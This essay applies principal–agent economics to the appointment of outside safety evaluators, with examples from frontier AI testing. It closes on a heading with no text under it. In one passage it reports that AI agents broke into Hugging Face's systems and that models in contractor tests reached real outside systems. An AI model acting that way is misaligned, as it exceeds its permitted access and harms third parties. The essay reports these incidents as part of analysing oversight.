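# Delegating Safety Decisions to Outside Parties Who Claim to Share One's Goals

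## What is handed over and how it can go wrong

Delegation is the transfer of a decision from one party to another. People often delegate safety decisions, as when a housebuyer relies on a surveyor or passengers rely on the inspectors who certify an aircraft. The *principal* is the party that hands over authority and bears the harm if someone misuses it. The *delegate* (economists usually write "agent") is the outside party that receives the authority, such as an auditor, evaluator or contractor. The delegate knows things the principal does not know and may want things the principal does not want. Economists call this difficulty the principal–agent problem.

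An *aligned* delegate decides as the principal would if the principal had the same information. Because the delegate may know things the principal doesn't, even an aligned delegate can reach verdicts that surprise the principal. Neither a surprising verdict nor a welcome one proves whether the delegate is acting in good faith.

### Four grades of authority

At the lowest grade, the delegate may only *advise*. A surveyor can tell a housebuyer that the roof is rotten, but the buyer is free to buy the house anyway and tell nobody. A delegate with authority to *publish* can make its findings public even if the maker of the product objects. A consumer magazine that crash-tests child seats has this authority, though it cannot stop a shop from selling a bad seat. A delegate with a *veto* can only block things. A lift inspector, for example, can close a lift but cannot make the owner run one. At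 the highest grade, the delegate *decides*, as a driving examiner does when passing or failing a learner, and nobody reviews the decision.

The degree of delegation limits the damage a bad delegate can do. A dishonest driving examiner puts a dangerous driver on the road directly, while a dishonest surveyor does harm only if a buyer acts on the advice. But restricting a delegate to advice offers less protection than it seems to, because a principal who cannot judge advice tends to follow it. The adviser then gains real authority (effective control over the decision), even though the principal keeps formal authority (the right to decide).

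AI companies use the two lower grades. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires some outside evaluators to get its approval before they publish, but that METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, can publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions.

### Why anyone delegates a safety decision

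The most common reason to delegate is expertise. More disclosure does little for readers who cannot interpret it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many safety-relevant details of "frontier" AI systems, defined as those no more than a year behind the state of the art, need expert judgement, and that developers have good grounds for keeping some of these details confidential. A developer's own staff have the expertise, but members of a close-knit team can persuade each other to dismiss their doubts. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed.

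A principal that could assess a system itself may still delegate the work to save time. If a bank and a ministry license the same AI model, each would otherwise have to run the same tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions may mislead within days or weeks as the system changes, so both would have to repeat the tests often. One shared assessment takes less work than many separate ones.

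Credibility with third parties is a stranger reason to delegate, because the party could make the judgement itself. A developer knows its own model better than any outsider, but it calls one in because customers and legislators have little reason to believe a company that assesses its own work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives secrecy as a further reason. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to evaluators and has them share their evidence and conclusions.

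Credibility is the easiest of the three reasons to abuse, because a careless company benefits from an outsider's approval as much as a careful one does, and perhaps more.

### Four kinds of bad delegate

Take an agency that must appoint a firm to clear or block product releases. A heater with a sticking safety valve comes up for review, and the firm clears it. The firm may have been any of these:

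- *Exploitative.* It professes the agency's goals in order to use the authority for its own. It found the fault and cleared the heater because the maker had promised it other work.
- *Partly divergent in its goals.* It does want safe heaters, and it also wants low costs and a good relationship with the maker. It ran the short test, saw nothing alarming and stopped there.
- *Captured.* It began aligned and has come, often unknowingly, to favour the party it judges. It saw the valve stick and accepted the assurance of the maker's engineers, whom it has known for years, that this never matters in use.
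- *Incompetent.* It wanted to find the fault, tested with a faulty gauge and found nothing.

The agency receives the same certificate in each case. It appointed the firm because it could not judge heaters itself, so it cannot tell from the certificate which of the four firms wrote it. An accident does not settle the matter either, because all four can claim they made an honest mistake. The claim is true for the incompetent firm, which makes it more believable when an exploitative firm says the same.

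A second, independent test of the heater would show that the clearance was wrong but not why, and the agency needs to know why before it can choose a remedy.

| Kind of delegate | Remedy that reaches the cause | Remedy that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | Screening before appointment; less authority; penalties backed by checks | Training, which teaches the firm to hide faults better |
| Partly divergent | Pay and terms that make careful work worth the firm's while | Appeals to the shared goal, which the firm already holds |
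| Captured | Distance from the maker; a second opinion from people who do not know it | Penalties for lying, since the firm believes its own verdict |
| Incompetent | Better methods, more time, or another firm | Rewards for candour, since the firm has nothing to confess |

Real cases are seldom so easy to classify. The nearest recent candidate for outright exploitation is Delve, a start-up that helps companies show that they comply with security standards. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recounts a whistleblower investigation which alleges that Delve produced fraudulent audit reports and fabricated evidence of security controls for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of this, and the allegations remain unproven. If they are true, customers relied on reports that looked much like honest ones.

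Divergent goals are easier to document, because some evaluators declare them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. METR also says that it takes no other payment from them and controls its own methods. Anthropic has engaged Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other firms, and the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. Neither case shows that anyone softened a finding.

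A harder case to classify followed a hack in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated. They stood by their findings, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. The public can't easily tell whether this concern was a second goal competing with candour. It could equally be what an aligned delegate would act on, if the public, knowing what the investigators knew, would also have accepted less frankness now in return for access later.

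Capture leaves even less evidence, since the captured party does not notice it. Outsiders can see the conditions in which it tends to develop. METR disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Such ties are partly a consequence of expertise. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people who know the subject will probably have crossed paths in their careers, and the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations. A principal that insists on outside parties with no such ties may end up with incompetent ones.

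Delegation can also go wrong through plain error. In 2026, several developers traced real break-ins to tests built by one contractor, Irregular. According to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular left machines running Claude open to the internet while the models had been told they were offline. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also calls the internet access unintentional. The test itself caused the harm, not a wrong clearance, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone intended it. When Martin asked whether other clients had the same problem, the company declined to say, citing its continuing investigation. That answer doesn't show whether the company had something to hide, since a firm following ordinary legal advice might also give it.

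A principal or an assessed party can also cause a competent delegate to do poor work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the GPT-6 Astra model before release, but got only four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time it had. Replacing the evaluator would not fix this kind of problem.

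### Hidden type and hidden action

The principal cannot see what the delegate wants (its *hidden type*) or what it does when nobody is watching (its *hidden action*).

Hidden type causes harm before the appointment, through what economists call adverse selection. The textbook case is the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of sound cars decline to sell, and the cars left on offer get worse. An agency that cannot tell careful testers from careless ones and pays both the same fee risks the same result, because careful testing costs more. Brundage and colleagues see this pattern among AI developers, where responsible developers bear higher safety costs while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less money.

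Hidden action, usually called moral hazard, causes harm after the decision has been delegated. Suppose the heater firm should test ten valves but tests only one. Its report can look the same either way. The firm doesn't need a bad motive to skip the tests, because it keeps the savings while the household bears the risk.

The principal screens for a delegate's type before appointing it, then uses inspection and pay to influence its actions. Two of the four kinds of bad delegate don't fit this scheme neatly. A captured firm passes even a properly conducted screening because its type changes later. An incompetent firm has the right goals but lacks the ability to achieve them. It may not know this itself, so testing its sincerity won't reveal the problem.

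### The two delegations in frontier AI

Frontier AI involves two separate delegations, and the same organisations often take part in both.

In one case, the public is the principal. Users, insurers and legislators rely on evaluators to judge developers, the companies that build frontier models. The evaluator could exploit the public by giving a lenient report in return for continued access or other business. The developer could also exploit the public by picking a compliant evaluator, or narrowing the questions, and then citing the evaluator's name. Developers can do this at present because they choose their evaluators. Two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said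 that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

An honest and able evaluator can also fail the public if misled by the developer. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest of their four levels, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. A clearance today therefore depends partly on the company's good faith.

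In the other delegation, the developer is the principal. It relies on evaluators and contractors to test its models, and they could exploit it by skimping on the work or passing its secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that developers take leaks seriously enough that the measures under discussion include having their own employees observe evaluators at work. Poor testing may be harder to guard against. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an SC Media commentary on the Irregular incidents, points out that the buyer of a test depends on the tester's infrastructure, much of which the buyer often cannot control. After the incidents, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems.

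Those systems belonged to outsiders. The developer bears only part of the harm when its delegate fails, so it has less reason than the public would to pay for close supervision.

The two delegations are easy to confuse, and the confusion benefits the developer. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors (evaluators who work inside the company). In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one researcher criticised the arrangement's "very narrow scopes". Goodfire, one of the four, will analyse models during training and publish findings, but the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. Such work may well make models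 safer, but OpenAI is the client, so it would be a mistake for the public to count Goodfire as a fourth independent judge.

### The agency's starting odds

The agency with the heaters is a simpler case, so it is useful for working through the problem. It must appoint one firm to clear or block each product release, which gives the firm the highest grade of authority. The agency cannot test the products itself. Before hearing from the firm, it sees an 80% chance that the firm is aligned and a 20% chance that it is exploitative, or odds of four to one.

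The numbers are illustrative and not based on a survey of testing firms. They also leave out partly divergent, captured or incompetent firms, which a real agency would have to consider. If the agency's odds were right and it made a hundred such appointments on the same evidence, about twenty would go to exploitative firms. Each of those firms could clear safe products correctly and give false clearances only to the few releases where doing so benefited it most.

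## What a stated intention is worth

Before the appointment, the heater firm tells the agency that they both want to keep dangerous heaters out of people's homes. Economists call a statement like this *cheap talk*, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it, nobody can check it, and it binds nobody. Cheap talk can still carry some information, and how much depends on how far the speaker's goals are from the listener's.

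### When a biased firm reports a fact

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model. An informed speaker sends any message it likes to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The listener knows how the speaker's wishes differ from its own and interprets the message accordingly.

To apply this to the heaters, suppose for now that the agency keeps the decision and asks the firm only for a report. Every heater has a highest safe pressure, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The firm finds this value by testing, and the agency then sets a legal limit. The agency wants the limit to equal the safe value, and its loss is the square of the difference between the two. The firm hopes for other work from the manufacturers, so it wants the limit to be 0.1 higher than the safe value. This 0.1 is the firm's bias, *b*.

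The agency cannot get honest exact figures from this firm. If the agency took the figures at face value, the firm would report 0.6 when it measured 0.5. If the agency subtracted 0.1 from every report, the firm would report 0.7 instead, and it could offset any other deduction in the same way.

Vaguer reports can be honest. Suppose the firm says only "low" or "high", and "low" means a safe value below 0.3. If the agency hears "low", it does best to set the limit at 0.15, the middle of that range. If it hears "high", it does best to set the limit at 0.65. A firm that measured 0.25 would like a limit of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". It would exaggerate a little if it could, but saying "high" would raise the limit more than it wants. A firm that measured exactly 0.3 wants a limit of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both limits, so it doesn't care which word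 it uses.

That point of indifference determines how many messages can work. At the boundary between two neighbouring ranges, the firm's preferred limit must lie halfway between the two limits that the agency would set. It follows that the upper range must be wider than the lower one by 4*b*, which is 0.4 here. Two ranges with widths of 0.3 and 0.7 satisfy this. Three ranges would have widths of *w*, *w* + 0.4 and *w* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. In general, *N* distinct messages can work only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1.

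The agency's expected loss follows from the widths. Within a range of width *w*, the average squared error is *w*²/12, and the safe value falls in that range with probability *w*, so each range adds *w*³/12 to the loss. For the two ranges this gives (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. With no report at all, the agency would set every limit at 0.5 and expect to lose 1/12, or about 0.083. Even a firm with a known bias therefore removes more than half of the agency's loss. The same calculation for other biases gives these figures:

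| Firm's bias | Most distinct messages | Agency's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.25, the firm and the agency both still want higher limits for heaters that can safely take higher pressure. But the firm cannot credibly tell the agency which heaters those are, because it would always prefer the agency to hear "high".

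These are also the best outcomes the agency can hope for. The agency may simply ignore the firm, and a firm that expects this has no reason to send meaningful messages. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that both sides do best on average when they use as many distinct messages as the bias allows. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such outcomes exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

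The firm's bias hurts the firm too. With two messages, its expected loss is about 0.041. If it could prove that it was reporting the exact value, the agency would set the limit there and the firm would lose only 0.01, the square of its bias. The agency would also lose only 0.01 if it let this firm set the limit itself, which bears on how much authority to hand over. A mildly biased firm therefore has a selfish reason to look for a way other than more talk to make itself believable.

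### When a firm talks about its own goals

In that model the agency knows the firm's bias, but an agency choosing a firm is still trying to find it out. Asking the firm directly achieves little, since a firm with a large bias gains from appearing to have none.

The agency began with an 80% chance that its firm was aligned. Suppose that every aligned firm claims to share the agency's goals, and that 95% of exploitative firms do too. Out of 100 firms, all 80 aligned ones and 19 of the 20 exploitative ones would make the claim. Since 80 of those 99 firms are aligned, hearing the claim raises the chance that the agency's firm is aligned from 80% to about 81%.

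The general rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is easiest to state in odds:

*odds after the statement = odds before it × (share of aligned firms that would make it ÷ share of exploitative firms that would make it)*

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the *likelihood ratio*. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, which raises the odds from 4:1 to about 4.2:1. To become 95% confident, the agency would need odds of 19:1, so the likelihood ratio would have to be 4.75. For the ratio to be that high, no more than about 21% of exploitative firms could be willing to make the required statement, even if every aligned firm made it.

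Warmth and fluency affect this calculation only through those two shares, and they may lower the agency's confidence. If 90% of aligned firms make such declarations and 95% of exploitative firms do, a profession of shared goals lowers the agency's confidence to about 79%. Repetition doesn't help much either. If a firm professes its goals in the brochure, at interview and again at the signing, the agency cannot multiply by 1.05 each time, because an exploitative firm that said it once will say it again.

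A firm's silence about whether it shares the agency's goals is more informative than a claim that it does, but such silence will be rare. Under the original assumptions, only an exploitative firm would stay silent. But if even one aligned firm in a hundred also did, a silent firm would have a 44% chance of being aligned. The agency should ask a silent firm why, but shouldn't reject it for its silence alone.

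### Why promises still change what people do

All of this assumes that a speaker feels no reluctance to lie, but experiments suggest that many people feel some. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had pairs of people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a one-time game for money. Player A could stay out, in which case both got $5, or could trust player B. If A trusted B, B chose whether to roll a die. If B didn't roll, B got $14 and A got nothing. If B rolled, B got only $10, and A got $12 unless the die came up 1, in which case A got nothing. An A who ended up with nothing could not tell whether B had chosen not to roll or had rolled a 1. The agency is in the same position when a cleared heater fails.

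A selfish B would never roll, whatever B had said beforehand, and a selfish A who knew this would stay out. In the experiment, 44% of Bs rolled when nobody could send messages, and 67% did when B could first write A a note. The share of pairs in which A trusted and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. Letting A write to B instead did not have this effect, as only 39% of Bs rolled. It seems to matter that the message comes from the person who will hold the power, so an agency may gain little by telling its delegate that safety is important.

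Some Bs used their note to promise that they would roll, and others wrote something else or nothing. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which both players got $7 if A stayed out. Across the two versions, 79% of those who promised rolled, against 33% of those who did not. Most of this gap comes from the $7 version, where the figures were 83% and 16%, compared with 75% and 56% in the $5 version. Bs chose whether to promise, so part of the gap may exist because those who already meant to roll were more likely to promise.

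An agency that only wants to predict conduct needn't separate these causes. Of the 52 people who rolled, 38 had promised to, compared with only 10 of the 39 who did not roll. The likelihood ratio is nearly 3, far above the 1.05 for the heater firm's claim. It is this high because three-quarters of the people who would let their partner down had not promised to roll, though a false promise carried no penalty and might have earned them $14 instead of $5.

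We shouldn't count on a company bidding for a contract to be as scrupulous. The temptation in the experiment was only $4, and bids customarily include a line about shared goals, written by someone paid to win the contract. But worry about what the experimenters might think doesn't seem to explain the results. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a rerun under a double-blind procedure designed to remove that worry, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

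Charness and Dufwenberg explained the effect by guilt. They argued that a promise raises the other person's hopes, and people dislike disappointing hopes they believe others hold. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested this against the simpler idea that people like to keep their word. He had 192 students in Jena exchange messages in pairs, and then a computer chose one of each pair to decide whether to roll. In half the pairs, it also gave the decider a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received from someone else. The partners did not know, so those who had received a promise had the same reason to hope whether or not the computer had switched them.

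Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they kept their original partner. When they faced a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else, they rolled 54% of the time, about as often as when nobody had promised the partner anything. Somebody else's promise therefore had little effect on what deciders did, even though their beliefs about what their partners expected did not differ significantly according to who had made the promise.

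If the finding carries over to organisations, it is a problem for them, because the director who promises careful testing usually isn't the technician who tests the valves. The technician may feel as little bound by the director's promise as Vanberg's deciders felt by a stranger's. Student experiments with small stakes can't establish that, but they suggest a precaution that takes little effort. The agency can ask the people who will do the testing to promise careful work, in their own words, to the people who will rely on it.

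### Sincere people who do not follow through

A promise may be sincere and still lead to little action. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a comparison group or to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something, then measured what they did. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64%.

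The true effect of intention is probably smaller still. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports 15 further experiments in which the treatment barely changed intentions (0.07) but behaviour still changed by 0.20. Some of the 0.36 change in behaviour must therefore have had other causes, such as greater confidence. Later reviews differ on the gap between the change in intentions and the change in behaviour. In one, covering 11 experiments on exercise, intentions changed by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15. In another, covering 25 experiments on exercise and diet, intentions changed by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41.

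Knowing when intentions fail is more useful to a principal than knowing the averages. Webb and Sheeran found that intentions had weaker effects when people had less control over the behaviour, when habit governed it, and when researchers followed them for more than about 11 weeks. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, steady intentions correlated more strongly with later behaviour (0.60) than intentions that wavered (0.27).

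A testing firm has managers and checklists that a person on a diet lacks, so these figures don't apply to it directly. But testing firms work under conditions that weaken intentions. The manufacturer controls the samples and often the timetable, the tests become routine, and the engagement lasts for years. SecureBio lost a day when it evaluated GPT-6 Astra, and good intentions could not make up for the lost time. The agency's 81% is the chance that the firm wants the right thing, so the chance that it will do the work properly is lower.

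Conner and Norman suggest that planning an action in advance and monitoring their progress may help people act on their intentions. The agency could ask the firm for a test plan with names and dates, which would help a sincere firm keep its promise and give the agency something to check.

### Sixteen AI companies and the White House

Evidence on how companies treat their promises is harder to get, but one large case exists. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to let people attack their models in search of faults (*red-teaming*), to share information about risks, and to secure their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it. The government attached no penalties and did not set up a way to monitor compliance.

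*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on evidence that they had complied with the eight commitments. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned the point for an indicator only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

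The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. All 16 companies had signed essentially the same text, so nobody could have told from the signature alone which companies would document most of the indicators and which would document few.

Companies scored well on promises that already suited them. All of them reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government. Of the eight commitments, securing model weights had the lowest average score. That average is 17% or 23%, depending on whether Palantir scored 0%, as in the paper's text, or 100%, as in its tables. The next lowest, at 34%, was the commitment to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities.

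A company may deserve a higher score than it received. It could guard its weights well and still get zero because it kept the details private, since publishing them might help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that at least one company documented each of the security indicators.

Other scores are probably too generous. The researchers relied on what companies chose to publish and left out leaks and press reports. They also gave credit for any real step, even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The highest-scoring commitment, on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaged 92% partly because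 companies that make neither passed automatically.

The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything. A company might have done the same without signing, and Wang and colleagues did not score any companies that never signed. They found that the first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. They suspect that the early group's existing practices fitted the promises better.

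The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements (24%), in good part because the commitments were vague. If careful readers with access to the documents disagree this often about whether a company has kept its word, the company has little to fear from breaking it.

### Statements worth more

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments fit the company's business and include a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. They also recommend that companies report publicly on what they have done, for example after six months. They praise a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken on each. A sceptic can use such a page to start checking whether the company has kept its commitments, though the page doesn't prove that it has.

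The heater firm could follow the same advice. Instead of professing a commitment to safety, it could write, "By 1 March we will pressure-test ten valves from every batch and send the agency all the readings, including failures. If we miss the date, we will refund the fee." An exploitative firm can profess a commitment to safety indefinitely without acting on it, but this longer statement would constrain it much more. Because the statement specifies a pressure test, the firm cannot later claim that it meant a visual inspection. The date stops the firm from describing the work as under way forever. The readings let another laboratory repeat the test. The refund stops the firm from quietly dropping the promise once it has the job.

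Each of these features helps only to the extent that it makes exploitative firms less willing to make the statement, or exposes them sooner when they do. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists have mostly studied two extremes: speakers who can say anything, and speakers who can keep quiet but cannot lie because the listener can verify what they say. Checkable wording moves the firm part of the way towards the second extreme if the agency actually checks, but the White House commitments made nobody responsible for checking.

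Requiring a precise promise can drive away aligned firms. Such a firm may refuse to promise to test ten valves per batch because it doesn't yet know what a new design will need. If aligned firms become less likely to make the promise, the likelihood ratio falls. The agency can reduce this problem by letting the firm revise its plan, as long as the firm gives its reasons before it sees the results. A firm can also keep a precise promise without serving its purpose. If it has promised to test ten valves, it may pick the ten soundest, so the agency should choose the valves itself.

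## Screening candidates before appointment

The agency can learn more from what candidates such as the heater firm are willing to do or accept to get the job than from their promises, even precise ones. Economists call an act a *costly signal* if an exploitative party would lose more by it than an aligned one would. In *screening*, the principal moves first, setting tests or terms that lead candidates to reveal their type before appointment.

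### When a signal separates the types

A signal separates aligned candidates from exploitative ones if aligned candidates would lose less by sending it than they would gain from the appointment, and exploitative candidates would lose more. Every aligned candidate then sends the signal and no exploitative one does.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out this condition for hiring. Some applicants will produce 2 units of output and others only 1. The employer cannot tell them apart, but it can see their education, which in this model does not raise their output. An amount *y* of education costs a less productive applicant *y* in money and effort, and a more productive one only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Education short of *y*\* or beyond it does not raise an applicant's pay, so each applicant gets either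 exactly *y*\* or none.

Any applicant nets 1 without education. Meeting an education requirement of *y*\* nets a less productive applicant 2 − *y*\*, so that applicant skips education if *y*\* is more than 1. It nets a more productive applicant 2 − *y*\*/2, so that applicant meets the requirement if *y*\* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates them. At 1.5, for example, the more productive applicant nets 1.25 with education, while the less productive one would net 0.5, compared with 1 without it.

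In this model, all workers gain equally from being taken for productive ones. A safety appointment may be worth more to an exploitative firm than to an aligned one, because the exploitative firm can sell false clearances. The more it can gain this way, the harder it is to screen out. If the firms' costs are as in Spence's example, and the appointment is worth 1 to the aligned firm and 1.5 to the exploitative one, the requirement must be between 1.5 and 2 to exclude only the exploitative firm. If the appointment is worth 2 or more to the exploitative firm, any requirement that excludes that firm also excludes the aligned one.

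An expensive requirement does not help an agency distinguish aligned firms from exploitative ones if the burden is the same for both. Spence points out that employers could learn nothing from education if it cost more productive and less productive workers the same. A $50,000 application fee has this defect. A rule that agency staff may walk in on any test without notice is better, because it would somewhat inconvenience an aligned firm but deprive an exploitative firm of much of the business it hoped to do.

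Some requirements persist even though they reveal nothing about the candidates. Suppose half of the applicants in Spence's model are the more productive kind, and the employer pays 1.5, the average output, to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. That education costs the less productive applicants 0.4, so even they gain by getting it, since 1.5 − 0.4 is more than 1. Everyone therefore meets the requirement and the employer learns nothing from it, but any applicant who skipped it would be worse off. A certificate that every testing firm holds may be a requirement of this kind.

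### Letting candidates choose their own terms

A principal can learn about candidates by offering them a choice of contracts instead of setting one requirement. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) analyses insurers that cannot tell risky customers from safe ones. The insurers offer full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a lower one. Risky customers choose full cover because they expect to claim, while safe customers accept some of the risk in return for the lower premium. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the deductible (the part of a loss that the customer bears) is just large enough to deter risky customers from choosing partial cover.

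Suppose a testing firm earns its money from manufacturers and pays the agency an annual licence fee. An aligned firm has a 2% chance each year of having a false clearance exposed, because it makes honest mistakes, while an exploitative firm has a 20% chance. The agency could offer the firm a choice of two contracts. One has a $10,000 fee and a $500,000 penalty for an exposed false clearance, and the other has a $60,000 fee and a $100,000 penalty.

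| Contract | Expected annual cost to an aligned firm | Expected annual cost to an exploitative firm |
|---|---|---|
| Low fee, high liability | $20,000 | $110,000 |
| High fee, low liability | $62,000 | $80,000 |

Each firm picks the contract that is cheaper for it, so its choice reveals its type. If the agency paid the firm instead, it would have to pay more under the contract with the higher liability, or no firm would choose that contract.

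Unlike an insurer, which will cover risky customers at the right price, the agency doesn't want an exploitative firm at all. But if the agency rejected every firm that chose the high fee, an exploitative firm would choose the low fee whenever it expected to make more than $110,000 a year from the post. The high-fee contract therefore has to lead to real work, though it could be work in which an exploitative firm would do less harm, such as tests that another laboratory always repeats.

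The menu also works only if the penalty deters exploitative firms. With these figures, any firm that puts its chance of exposure below 12.5% will prefer the low-fee contract. If exploitative firms hide their false clearances well enough to cut that chance from 20% to 5%, they will choose the same contract as aligned firms. A shell company with only $50,000 to lose will choose it even at a 20% chance of exposure, because it would pay the $10,000 fee and expect to lose another $10,000, the same total as an aligned firm. The agency could prevent this by requiring the company to deposit the full penalty in advance.

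A testing firm could also have someone else cover its liability. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko revisited the insurance model and allowed customers to hide some of their contracts. In their version, all customers buy the same basic policy, and the risky ones secretly buy more cover elsewhere. An exploitative firm could likewise accept the high liability after a manufacturer had privately agreed to pay any penalty. The agency should ban such agreements and ask about them, but it may still fail to detect them.

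### Signs that can be copied

Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta argue in "Trust in Signs" (2001) that observers cannot see the qualities that make someone trustworthy, such as honesty or concern for others. They can see only signs of those qualities, such as a manner of speaking or a record of repaying loans. Untrustworthy people have a reason to copy whichever signs observers rely on, which Bacharach and Gambetta call *mimicry*. The observer must therefore judge whether a sign of honesty is genuine. This can be easier than judging honesty directly, because it depends on how hard it would be for a dishonest person to produce the sign.

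Gambetta and Hamill studied taxi drivers in Belfast and New York to see whether people reason like this when mistakes are dangerous (*Streetwise*, 2005). Robbers had often attacked drivers in New York, and drivers in Belfast had been targets of sectarian violence. A driver has a few seconds to decide whether a stranger is a real passenger or is posing as one. The two sociologists interviewed more than 100 drivers, rode with some of them, and talked to passengers, including a few who had posed as good customers to rob a driver or leave without paying.

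According to Möllering's (2006) review of the book, drivers preferred older people to younger ones, women to men, people travelling alone to groups, and people they knew to strangers. They preferred passengers who telephoned to those who hailed them in the street. They liked passengers who seemed calm, candid and absorbed in their own affairs, and were wary of anyone who asked a lot of questions. Drivers also relied on local knowledge. In Belfast, a sober passenger on a Saturday night aroused suspicion, and New York drivers particularly dreaded teenage girls.

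These signs differ in how easily a robber could copy them. Anybody can smile and stay calm for a minute, but it is much harder for a young man to pass for an old woman, or for a stranger to pass for a regular customer whose face the driver knows. The hardest signs to copy also take no effort from the people they truly describe. The agency should look for signs in testing firms that are likewise easy for an aligned firm to show and hard for others to fake. For example, an aligned firm that has kept all its raw readings for ten years can produce them in an afternoon, while a firm that never took the readings would have to invent ten years of them.

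Drivers also relied on combinations of signs, which Gambetta and Hamill regard as far more reliable than single signs. Even the combinations were imperfect, and many drivers said they went by gut feeling. Möllering thinks the book attributes too much to reading signs. He sees such prediction as a way of managing risk, and trust as what lets drivers keep working when the signs are not enough. His objection doesn't undermine the advice to look for signs that are hard to copy, but it does imply that the agency will still be unsure after screening.

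The book cannot show how often the drivers were right, because nobody knows what the passengers they refused would have done. Some of their preferences were also plainly unfair. Drivers preferred white passengers to black ones, and Catholic and Protestant drivers each preferred passengers from their own side. A driver who refuses an honest passenger never finds out he was wrong. Spence describes the same problem among employers, whose beliefs about a group can go uncorrected because they never hire anyone from it.

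### Four checks on a candidate

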